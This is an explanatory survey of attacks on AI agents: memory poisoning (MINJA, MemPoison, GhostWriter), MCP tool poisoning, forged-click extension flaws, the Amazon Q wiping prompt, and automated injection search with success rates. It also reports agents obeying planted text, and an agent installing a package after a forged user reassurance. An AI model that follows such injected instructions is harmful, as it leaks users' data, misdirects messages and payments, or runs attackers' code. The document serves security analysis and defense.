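The test with 5,842 records also included a language model that screens each question before the agent stores anything. This model flagged 68% of MINJA's records about patients and 83% of those about medications. The attack's success rate then fell to 8% for patients and zero for medications.

Chen, Gao and colleagues designed their own attack, MAFIA, to get past such screening. It states the false link between two patients or drugs as a brief fact about the database instead of an instruction. The auditor flagged at most 7.4% of these records, and the attack succeeded in up to 90.7% of cases after screening. A stricter auditor caught every version of the false link but also flagged all 24 legitimate notes about merged patient records. Hospitals do merge records, so an honest note can resemble the attack, and the text alone may not be enough to tell them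 apart. It would help more to know who wrote the note and whether that person had the right to merge records.

Unlike MINJA, MAFIA also requires the agent to reveal what other users have asked. Before planting any records, the attacker asks the agent up to 300 questions designed to draw out this information, and uses the answers to decide where planted records will have the most effect. This costs about $1.50 in model fees for each set of nine targets. The disclosure of other users' questions is itself a leak, which a developer could close.

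Sunil and colleagues had a model score how trustworthy each candidate record was. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, which kept the memory free of malicious records but left it useless. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 records, including 54 malicious ones, and gave all 82 a perfect score.

### Memory that selects and rewrites

In many newer memory systems, a language model picks out the facts that seem worth keeping and rewrites them in its own words, rather than storing whole conversations. Wang and colleagues tested three such systems, each with 2,000 legitimate entries, and found that this selective memory disrupted the older attacks. AgentPoison's success rate was 43 to 72% with plain storage, but with selective memory it never exceeded 31% and was close to zero in most tests. MINJA's success rate reached at most 26%. The rewriting often dropped AgentPoison's secret phrase as noise or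 stored it apart from the harmful content, and it broke up the chains of reasoning that MINJA relies on.

For this comparison, the team made AgentPoison deliver its records through conversation. An attacker with the database access that AgentPoison originally assumed could bypass the selection step by writing records directly to the database, so the low rates apply only to attackers without that access.

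Wang and colleagues' own attack, MemPoison, also uses a secret phrase but disguises it as the name of a person, place or organization, because models usually copy names unchanged when they rewrite text. It joins the name and the harmful content in one statement so the system stores them together. MemPoison succeeded 77 to 95% of the time on the three selective systems, and one planted entry was enough.

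The attacker doesn't need database access. They don't need the victim's embedding model either, because a phrase developed on a freely available model also worked with others. But MemPoison again requires, as AgentPoison did, that the phrase appear in a later request. The success rates come from test questions that already contained the phrase, so they don't account for the chance that it never appears. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the phrase in a web page or document that the victim will ask the agent to read, or choosing a phrase that suits the victim's habits. An attacker who uses a page or document may have to reach the victim twice, once to plant the memory and again to activate it.

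### Planting a memory through a document or an email

An attacker who shares no memory with the victim can plant text in something the victim's assistant reads. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls only a document, web page or similar content that the user brings into a conversation. Text hidden in that content leads the assistant to save a false fact about the user, such as a preferred brand or a standing wish to upload files to a certain address. The attacker needs no account with the assistant and doesn't have to be present when the memory takes effect.

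The team used a program to develop one template that works with many documents and false memories. The results below are for memories meant to change what an agent does. The saving rates are for assistants that write their own memories. The last two columns cover later requests on a related topic. For the retrieval rates, a separate model chose which stored memories the assistant received.

| Model | False memory saved | Retrieved later | Followed once retrieved |
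|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude resisted the attack almost entirely by refusing to save false memories. It refused less often when the memories were about preferences and beliefs, and saved 64% of those. Once a false memory was in place, Claude followed it more than half the time.

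The false memory had much more effect when the user's later request was related to it. On unrelated requests, the software retrieved it at most 18% of the time. Across all three stages, attacks aimed at an agent's actions succeeded in 3 to 66% of cases on related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% on unrelated ones. Attacks on preferences and beliefs succeeded in 41 to 74% of cases on related requests and 0 to 1% on unrelated ones. The attacker can't control what the user asks next, but can choose a false memory about something the user does often.

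Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 trials on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The team used only attacks that had already succeeded in its simulations, which explains how Claude could do badly here but well in the table. The trials show that an attack that works in simulation usually plants its memory in the real product too, but they don't measure how often a new attack would work or what the assistants later did with the memories.

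In these tests the user had to hand over the document. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that removes that step. It targets a personal assistant that watches the user's inbox and automatically stores what arrives. The attacker sends one email, which might claim that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves this, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agents and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted memories, and about 60% later took effect.

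People have long received emails with false changes of address, which work only if the recipient believes them and acts on them. When an assistant processes the email, the user may never read it, and the assistant later supplies the false address from memory as if it were established. The attacker can be an outsider, though an employee or supplier who knows the names of colleagues and projects can write a more convincing message.

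Torres and colleagues call the attacks in AgentPoison and MINJA impractical because the attacker needs access to the memory or to the agent itself. That criticism is fair for a personal assistant, where a MINJA attacker would need the victim's password, but less so for a shared agent, where the attacker already has an account.

### How long a planted memory lasts

GhostWriter's 60% doesn't show how the effect changes as the assistant stores more. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text through long series of tasks on five memory systems. The attacker controls only one result from one of the agent's tools, such as the text of an email. When the tasks in a series were similar, text that the researchers had refined for each system changed the agent's behavior in 9 to 46% of later tasks.

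When the agent began with about 50 earlier conversations in its memory, the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0 and 5%. The retest by Sunil and colleagues also found that a store of legitimate records weakens an attack. But on the worst-affected of the five systems, the planted text still affected at least one later task in 45% of the series. This second figure is more relevant for an attacker who needs only one diverted payment. On another system, Letta, the attack never worked when the memory held those conversations, although Letta had been among the most vulnerable without them.

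An agent that follows a poisoned record may also save an account of what it did, and that account becomes a second poisoned record. Yang and colleagues saw this on all five systems. Deleting the original email, or even the first false memory, may therefore not end the attack.

### One precondition exchanged for another

Other recent attacks also remove one requirement and add another. In *InjecMEM* (2026), the attacker sends the agent a single message, far fewer than MINJA needs, but in the paper's first setting also has access to the internal parameters of the agent's language model. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who only publishes content and never contacts the victim's system. This attacker must know what kind of questions the victim will ask, and builds a substitute memory to practice on. The attack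 in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs no malicious record, but the attacker must be able to read what the agent stores from the attacker's own tasks.

| Attack | How the record gets into memory | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | The attacker writes it to the database | A later request contains the secret phrase |
| MINJA | The attacker asks the agent questions | The victim shares the memory and asks about the same subject |
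| MAFIA | The attacker asks the agent questions | As for MINJA, and the agent reveals other users' questions |
| MemPoison | The attacker talks to a shared agent, or the victim's agent reads outside content | A later request contains the secret phrase |
| Hidden in Memory | The victim gives the assistant a document or page | A later request is on a related topic |
| GhostWriter | The attacker sends an email | The assistant stores incoming mail, and a later request is on a related topic |

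MINJA requires an ordinary account instead of database access, so any user of a shared agent can carry out the attack, not just a few administrators. GhostWriter opens the attack to anyone with the victim's email address, but the attacker must wait for a suitable request. An attack that needs a secret phrase in a later request is harder to carry out, because most users would never type the phrase by chance.

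These routes also need different defenses. Giving each user a separate memory stops MINJA and MAFIA unless the attacker takes over the victim's account, but it does nothing against GhostWriter, whose email goes straight into the victim's own memory. An assistant that saved nothing from outside content would resist GhostWriter, but it would also have no record of a deadline a client changed by email.

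## Installed extensions, tools and write access to source code

People install browser extensions, MCP servers and code editor plug-ins on their own systems, and strangers usually wrote them. An attacker who supplies one, or who can change its source code, starts with some privileged access inside the victim's browser, agent or computer. That access may be enough to do serious harm without an agent.

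### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click and type in accounts where the user is already logged in. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security reported that any other extension able to run a script on claude.ai, Claude's website, could make Claude start a task without the user. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the extension's current version and confirmed the flaw.

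Claude for Chrome had a flaw called ClaudeBleed: it accepted commands from claude.ai without checking which script on the page had sent them. LayerX, the firm that found the flaw, showed that an extension with no special permissions could give Claude any prompt, get around the user's confirmation and act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub.

In May, Anthropic limited such commands to nine fixed tasks. Three were practice exercises for new users, three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. The user starts a task by clicking a button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the mark, so another extension could forge the click. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the May patch didn't change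 who could send the commands.

The attacker here forges a trigger and puts no instructions in anything Claude reads. Anthropic wrote all nine prompts. Manifold still classified the attack as indirect prompt injection. The forgery worked with every Claude model that Manifold tried. As with the ServiceNow impersonation flaw, a model better at resisting injection would not have helped.

How much an attacker gains by using Claude depends on the rogue extension's own permissions. An extension that can run only on claude.ai can read the user's conversations there, but it needs Claude to open their Gmail. An extension with access to every website could read the Gmail page itself. The Hacker News also doesn't describe how the rogue extension would receive what Claude had read. The extension wouldn't need to receive anything for a task that changes something, such as modifying Salesforce leads, which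 TechRadar lists among the nine tasks.

By default, Claude asked the user to approve the task before it read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 (high). For users who had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without asking for approval, and Manifold raised the rating to 9.6 (critical). Manifold also found that a setting in the URL of Claude's side panel could turn off approval, but only Claude for Chrome could set it.

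Manifold reported both problems on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and then closed them. It told Manifold that the ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It did not consider the address setting a flaw, because Claude for Chrome uses it only for tasks the user has told it to run unattended. By June 9, Anthropic had marked its internal report on the underlying problem as resolved, but the relevant code was unchanged in the July 7 version. Anthropic had not responded publicly by July 14.

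In August, Anthropic took the extension out of beta and let Claude approve its own actions by default. The announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, explains that a classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. With all safeguards on, no attack in the company's injection tests succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. The announcement doesn't mention forged clicks. The classifier probably wouldn't stop one, because a forged click makes the task the attacker chose look like the user's request.

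### From a web page to the whole computer

Two later reports from the company Forever Security describe larger gains for attackers. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) covers an extension that took over the AI in five browser products. The extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. Each product's assistant accepted commands from one trusted website, and the extension inserted its own code into that site's page.

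| Product | What the extension gained | Bounty paid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone | $7,000 |
| Comet | Local files, screenshots, browsing history and control of the agent | $7,000 |
| Edge | Control of the agent | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | $600 |

Browsers let extensions change pages but not control the browser. On Chrome and Comet, the assistant therefore gave the extension a kind of control it would not otherwise have had. Control of the agent alone may be less useful to an extension that can already change every page the user visits.

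*ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) described how an extension could run programs on the user's computer through Dispatch. Dispatch sends tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on the computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from anything logged in to claude.ai, including a script that an extension ran there.

In Weizman's test, the script sent Claude four prompts asking it to install a software package. Claude held off at first because the package was unfamiliar, but went ahead after a reassuring follow-up message written as if by the user. The script controlled the page where the approval boxes appeared, so it clicked every "Allow" button. The package opened the Calculator app, a harmless stand-in for whatever an attacker might want to run. Unlike Manifold's attacker, the attacker here wrote the instructions, which Claude received as the user's own words.

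Weizman accepts that a malicious extension is already a serious compromise, since it can read sensitive pages and act in the user's accounts. But the browser wouldn't have let the extension install software. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) adds that an extension on a home computer could reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account. Forever Security described this route but didn't demonstrate it, and reported no real attacks.

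### A tool whose description changed after approval

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server supplies a description of each tool it offers, and the model uses these descriptions to decide which tool to use. On April 1, 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in those descriptions. Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated such an attack.

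The victim had connected the code editor Cursor to a legitimate server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to the attacker's server, which offered a random fact of the day. When the victim approved the fact tool, its description was harmless. The second time the attacker's server started, it supplied a different description, with instructions for the agent to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the victim's earlier chats. Programs such as Cursor didn't notify users when a description changed.

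The agent never had to use the fact tool, because the model had already read the tool's description. The attack took effect when the user had the agent send a WhatsApp message. It could then use WhatsApp to leak any chat history that the agent had already loaded.

Cursor still asked the user to approve the message. But the approval box showed a phone number rather than a contact's name, and the message looked like a short greeting. The stolen chats were past the right edge of the box, visible only by scrolling sideways. A careful user might have noticed the strange number, though many people don't know their friends' numbers by heart.

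Invariant connected the malicious server itself, so the demonstration doesn't show how hard it would be to get a victim to connect it. The attacker's options without an agent depend on where the server runs. If it runs on the victim's computer with the victim's rights, it can usually read their files directly. A flaw in one WhatsApp server made for Claude let any program running under the same user account send WhatsApp messages until a later version fixed it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026). A malicious program could therefore have sent messages without fooling a model.

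If the attacker's server runs elsewhere, or in a sandbox that cuts it off from the rest of the computer, it can't reach the victim's WhatsApp directly, so all of the access comes from the agent. Invariant notes that a sandbox wouldn't stop the attack, which relies only on the model following a tool description.

Invariant then tried the attack without a malicious server. The attacker needed only the victim's WhatsApp number, and sent them a message that the agent would read when it listed their chats. The message led the agent to leak the victim's contacts. Invariant found this version slightly harder, and had to make the text look like part of the WhatsApp server's own output. Invariant suggests that models may give a tool's description more weight than its results. It gives no success rates for either version, but a stranger could evidently do part of what the malicious server's owner could.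 The owner could also control the timing, since the server could switch descriptions for a short period or for selected users.

### A destructive prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, Amazon released a version containing an attacker's prompt. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the prompt instructed an agent to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources.

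AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to a GitHub token with excessive permissions. Amazon had given this token to CodeBuild, its service for building and testing software. In a separate bulletin, AWS (2025) explains that CodeBuild could automatically build a pull request, which meant running the submitter's code. The attacker used a pull request to extract the token from the build machine's memory. The token allowed changes to the repository, so the attacker could then add code directly.

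HackMag's *Hacker Injected Data Destruction Commands into Amazon’s AI Assistant* dates the pull request to late June and says it came from an account with no access rights. The attacker added the prompt on July 13, and Amazon included it in version 1.84.0 on July 17. The assistant had more than 950,000 installs.

Write access to Amazon's source code is privileged, but this attacker got it through an input open to anyone with a GitHub account. Far more people could therefore have attempted the attack than officially had write access. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes a later misconfiguration in CodeBuild that also allowed outsiders to take over AWS repositories. AWS fixed it and added an option to require approval before building a pull request.

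The prompt did no damage because a syntax error kept the code around it from running. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had made no changes to customers' systems. Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* describes code meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent whenever the editor extension started. Even without the error, the attack would have worked only if that agent was installed on the computer and the model carried out the instructions.

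The agent gave this attacker little or no extra power. Code in an editor extension can normally delete the user's files directly and more reliably than a model, which might refuse or make mistakes. The attacker told 404 Media that they could have done much more damage and wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater", which may explain why they used a prompt instead of code.

In the Cline incident, the attacker probably obtained the credentials to publish ordinary code through an injected agent. Here, the attacker used a flaw in an ordinary build system to publish instructions for an agent. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also advised customers not to build outsiders' pull requests automatically.

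### Whether the victim's consent puts an attack out of scope

Software companies often decline to treat an attack as a flaw if the victim first had to trust the attacker's software. In May 2026, Adversa AI reported such an attack, TrustFall, on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A project folder can contain a configuration file that names MCP servers, which can be programs included with the project. Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder when they open it, and if they agree, it can start those programs. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model because a user who accepts "Yes, I trust this folder" has consented to the project's full configuration.

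A good argument for this is that developers often open a project to run its code, and that code could do the same harm without an agent. No company can protect a computer from every program its owner chooses to run, and users who see too many warnings stop reading them.

Adversa replies that people approve folders routinely and may not know what they are approving. It found the same behavior in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. In SecurityWeek, its spokesperson Serge Malenkovich says one press of Enter is enough on any of them, because "trust" is the default answer. A developer who only wants to read a stranger's code could easily start the stranger's programs. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* compares the wording of the prompts. Gemini CLI lists the MCP servers by name, Cursor CLI mentions MCP only in general terms,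 and Copilot CLI doesn't mention it. Claude Code once let users trust a folder with MCP disabled, but no longer offers that option.

Adversa AI points out that no consent dialog appears when Claude Code runs automatically on a build server, so a pull request can start the attacker's program without anyone agreeing to it. Adversa recommends running Claude Code this way only on code that someone has already reviewed.

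Anthropic also declined to fix a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, packages that connect Claude to other services and to programs on the user's computer. In February 2026, LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described how a calendar event could make Claude run an attacker's code. The user only had to ask Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it". Anthropic said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

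This refusal is harder to defend than the one on TrustFall. The user had chosen to trust the extensions, but not the person who wrote the calendar event. That person had no access to the user's machine, and needed Claude to pass instructions from the calendar to a tool that runs commands. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts. The disagreement was over whether vendors should ship safe products or customers' security chiefs should adjust the settings.

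Other companies have fixed flaws that required similar consent. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (June 2026) announced that configuration files in a malicious project could run commands through Amazon Q Developer. The user first had to trust the project, as in TrustFall, but AWS still gave the flaw a CVE number, an entry in the public catalog of software flaws. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that Amazon now requires explicit approval before any MCP server starts. This second approval is a small change that lets users trust a folder without also agreeing to run its servers.

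| Flaw | What the victim had accepted | Vendor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| TrustFall in Claude Code | A project folder | Anthropic declined the report |
| Project files in Amazon Q Developer | A project folder | AWS fixed it and issued a CVE |
| Claude Desktop Extensions | Extensions with access to the computer | Anthropic declined to fix it |
| Dispatch | A browser extension, and Dispatch itself | Anthropic accepted the report and planned to retire Dispatch |
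| AI assistants in Chrome and Edge | A browser extension | Google and Microsoft fixed them and each flaw received a CVE |

Anthropic's decisions vary. It accepted the Dispatch report even though the attack needed a rogue extension. It closed the report as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally, and told Forever Security that it aimed to retire Dispatch by the end of October. In early November, Anthropic still told some existing users on its help page that they "can keep using it for now." Weizman says that extensions can carry out the same attack through two other Claude features, but the write-up includes no test of them.

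Weizman argues that being logged in to a website doesn't show that the user authorized a command on their computer. An approval can also remain in effect after the approved software changes. Invariant's tool changed its description after the user had accepted it, and a compromised update can make a legitimate browser extension malicious. A program could require new approval whenever a tool's description changes, but this wouldn't help in the Dispatch attack, where the script clicked the approval buttons.

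The argument that the user consented is strongest when the approved software could have done the harm without the agent, as with code from a project that the developer meant to run. It is much weaker when a user lets an extension change one website and an agent then lets that extension install programs. The agent's maker created that extra access and is usually the only party that can remove it without taking the feature away from the user.

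## What the attacker must know about the agent, and how many attempts it takes

An attacker who can put text in front of an agent must still word it so that the agent does what the attacker wants. It would help to know the language model's parameters, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools the agent can use, and the task the user will give it. Of these, only the parameters of a closed model are well guarded.

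| Knowledge | How an outsider might get it |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Download them, if the model's maker has released them |
| The system prompt | Read it in a public project, or get the product to reveal it |
| The tools | Read the documentation, or subscribe to the product and try it |
| The user's task | Guess it from the place where the text will appear |

Cline's workflow file was public, and Aim's team could study Copilot for months because Microsoft sells it to anyone. A company's private agent is harder to study, but its builders may have used a model and tools that an attacker can also buy.

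*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* assumes that the attacker knows how the agent works, including its tools and the format of its prompts. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from 19th-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. The rule is sensible for a designer, but it can overstate the danger from an attacker who has never seen the agent. However, the attacker may not need all of this knowledge, because the agent's context already describes its tools and how to call them. The attacker can therefore state a goal in plain words and leave the model to work out the details.

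### An experiment with and without the model's parameters

That paper compared two ways of writing injections automatically. It used AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents handle office files and email, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. Pairing five user requests with four malicious goals in each of these four domains gave 80 combinations. An attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had carried out the malicious action.

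The white-box method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), places 15 tokens before the attacker's goal and 15 after it. It uses the model's parameters to calculate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the goal. It tries 256 candidates, keeps the best one and repeats this 800 times. The result is usually a plain instruction surrounded by gibberish.

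The black-box method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), has another language model write the injections. GPT-5 wrote several, the team tried each on the target agent, and GPT-5-mini scored how far the agent had gone toward the attacker's goal. GPT-5 then rewrote the most promising ones, for up to five levels of revision. These injections read like ordinary text.

TAP doesn't require access to the target's parameters, but it does require seeing the target's replies and tool calls after every attempt. An attacker who emails a stranger sees neither, so in practice they would run the search on their own copy of the agent.

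The team tested both methods with an attacker who knew the exact request and one who didn't. The second attacker had to find a single wording that worked across 18 sample combinations of requests and goals.

| Method | Exact request known | Success against Qwen3-4B | Success against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG | No | 24.1% | Under 1% |
| TAP | Yes | 44.6% | 4.5% |
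| TAP | No | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Anyone can download Qwen3-4B, a small model, but GPT-5's parameters are secret, so the GCG attacks on GPT-5 reused injections developed on open models. Gemma3-4B, the third model tested, resisted GCG better than Qwen3-4B but was worse at ordinary tasks, so part of its resistance may have been due to its weaker abilities.

An attacker who has the parameters can still use TAP, so having them can't make the attacker weaker. The result means that GCG is a poor way to use them. In two of the four domains, the team replaced GCG's calculated token choices with random ones, and the success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% for the standard method. The random version still needed the model to pick the best candidates, but the calculation that distinguishes GCG didn't improve the success rate. Parameters may be more useful when the attack can't use words, as in WebInject's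 barely visible changes to a page's pixels.

Attacks succeeded more often when a stronger model wrote them, especially when the attacker did not know the user's request. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the success rate against Qwen fell from 44.6% to 36.6% for known requests and from 45.2% to 10.7% for unknown ones. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an injection, or included a warning to the target about the injection. An attacker can buy access to a stronger model, and the search is quick. TAP took about 0.6 hours for a known request and 2.4 hours for a single wording meant to work on many requests.

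### What knowledge of the task is worth

Attackers using TAP gained no advantage on average from knowing the exact request, but WASP's attackers did better when they knew it. WASP's handwritten injections referred to the request, whereas TAP could search for wording that didn't depend on it.

The general kind of work the agent did still mattered against GPT-5. The 18 sample combinations covered office work, banking and Slack, but not travel. On travel tasks, the resulting TAP injections worked nearly as well as before against Qwen but never worked against GPT-5.

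The wording of the successful injections helps explain this. Qwen often obeyed text that claimed authority, sometimes on the first try. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims. The injections that worked on it resembled material the agent would normally find, such as payment details in a bill, or presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could serve the user. An attacker has to know that the agent reads bills to write a convincing one. As models get better at ignoring blunt commands, knowing about the user's work probably becomes more useful to an attacker.

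GPT-5 also tended to ask for more details before acting, even when the injection told it not to. That usually stopped the attack, because an attacker who has only planted text in a document can't answer.

### Practicing on a different model

An attacker who can't get a closed model's parameters might develop an injection on an open model and hope it also works on the target. The team tested this with 20 combinations, using GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B. The injections succeeded 22 to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 1.9% for injections written for one request and 7.7% for those written for many.

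Given these numbers, it helps an attacker to know the model's family. If a company builds its agent on a large Qwen model, an attacker can practice on a small one for free. However, the test used only one source model, and the team notes that an injection developed on several models at once might carry over better to others.

Injections in ordinary language may carry over from one model to another more easily than gibberish. Some of the emails from LLMail-Inject worked unchanged on GPT-5, though contestants had written them for other models. But in another public contest that the paper cites, 95 attacks that worked on Qwen failed on every closed model.

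Anyone can attack a closed model by paying to query it and running TAP on it directly. Keeping the parameters secret rules out GCG, but GCG was the less effective method in this experiment.

### One live agent and five entry points

AgentDojo is a simulation. *LivePI* instead tested the agent OpenClaw on a rented server, with working email, chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. The attacker's goals included forwarding a summary of the inbox, turning off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. The team ran the same 169 attacks with each of five models:

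| Entry point | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 12% | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| File on the server | 50 | 0% | 30% | 50% | 34% | 12% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web page | 50 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 29.6% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 16.6% |

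The group-chat attacks were plain requests that mentioned the agent in a shared WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack group. The attacker had to be in the group, but didn't need permission to message the agent privately. The team inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it tagged group members' messages as coming from the user, while it tagged emails and web pages as tool results. The models therefore received a stranger's request as if the user had sent it. Even a model that respected its role tags perfectly could have obeyed, so the flaw has to be fixed in OpenClaw rather than in the model.

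The repository attacks put the harmful behavior in code that the agent installed or ran, which makes them closer to ordinary malware. Four cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that the agent would run a stranger's code during a setup task.

An outsider usually needs more access to place a file on someone's server than to send an email. All of the five models except Claude Opus 4.6 were also more likely to obey an instruction in a file than one in an email. Instructions on web pages, which almost anyone can publish, worked only against Gemini.

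The overall rates depend heavily on how many attacks the team wrote for each entry point. Web pages account for 50 of the 169 attacks and group chat for only 15. If all five entry points counted equally, Claude's rate would rise from 10.7% to about 30%, and Gemini's from 29.6% to about 52%. Neither weighting describes a particular user, whose agent might read email often and never join a group chat.

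Most of the attacks came from ready-made templates, and the team ran each case once per model. This attacker knew roughly what the agent could do but never learned from a failure. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the team also tested a defense that filtered the agent's input and checked its tool calls against a set of rules. The defense stopped every attack and interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But the team had written some of the rules with the attacks' goals in mind, and again nobody rewrote the attacks to get around them.

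### How success adds up over repeated attempts

An attack that rarely works on a single try can still be likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat it many times. Suppose each try independently has a 1% chance of success. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if each of *n* independent tries has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

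Measured rates grow more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time:

| Tries | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap arises largely because some targets are easier to attack than others. If an attack always works on one target in 100 and never on the other 99, its success rate is 1% after one try and still 1% after 100. Real tests fall between this extreme and full independence between tries. In the AgentDojo experiment, TAP succeeded against GPT-5 at almost the same average rate whether or not the attacker knew the request. But over four separate searches, the injections written for many requests succeeded at least once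 on 30% of the combinations, compared with about 14% for those written for a known request, which worked more reliably but on fewer targets.

Sending one email to 100 companies isn't 100 independent tries either. If all the companies use the same assistant and its filter recognizes the email, the attack will probably fail at all of them. If the filter misses it, many of the companies may be vulnerable at once.

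The formula also doesn't account for the attacker learning from earlier attempts. With enough feedback, as in LLMail-Inject, an attacker may be much more likely to succeed on the hundredth try than on the first.

Real victims can notice failed attempts and respond. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of alerting someone who blocks the attacker for good. Detection is twice as likely as success to come first, so the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is at most one in three, however many attempts they plan. A defender can lower that chance by detecting more attempts, even if the model is no harder to fool. An attacker who practices on their own copy of the agent avoids this risk, so limiting the number of messages a stranger can send may do little against someone who has already finished developing their injection.

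### What the AI companies report

AI companies publish many of their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives several attack success rates. They vary with the setting, the number of attempts and whether the model has extra safeguards, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The table also includes results for the same model from *LivePI*.

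| Where the agent met the attack | Tries | Extra safeguards | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding environment | 200 | No | 0% |
| Email in LivePI | 1 per case | No | 2% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Group chat in LivePI | 1 per case | No | 100% |

Opus 4.6 can look immune to prompt injection or helpless against it, depending on which row is quoted. For the graphical interface, the rate for one try matters to a stranger who gets a single chance to plant text, while the rate for 200 tries matters to a defender facing a persistent attacker.

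Comparing different tests can even reverse the apparent trend. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports on Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. In a browser test without safeguards, 31.5% of tries against Opus 4.8 succeeded, down from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's rate was 0.5%. Comparing the 31.5% with the 17.8% for Opus 4.6, which comes from a different test, could wrongly suggest that Anthropic's models had become easier to fool.

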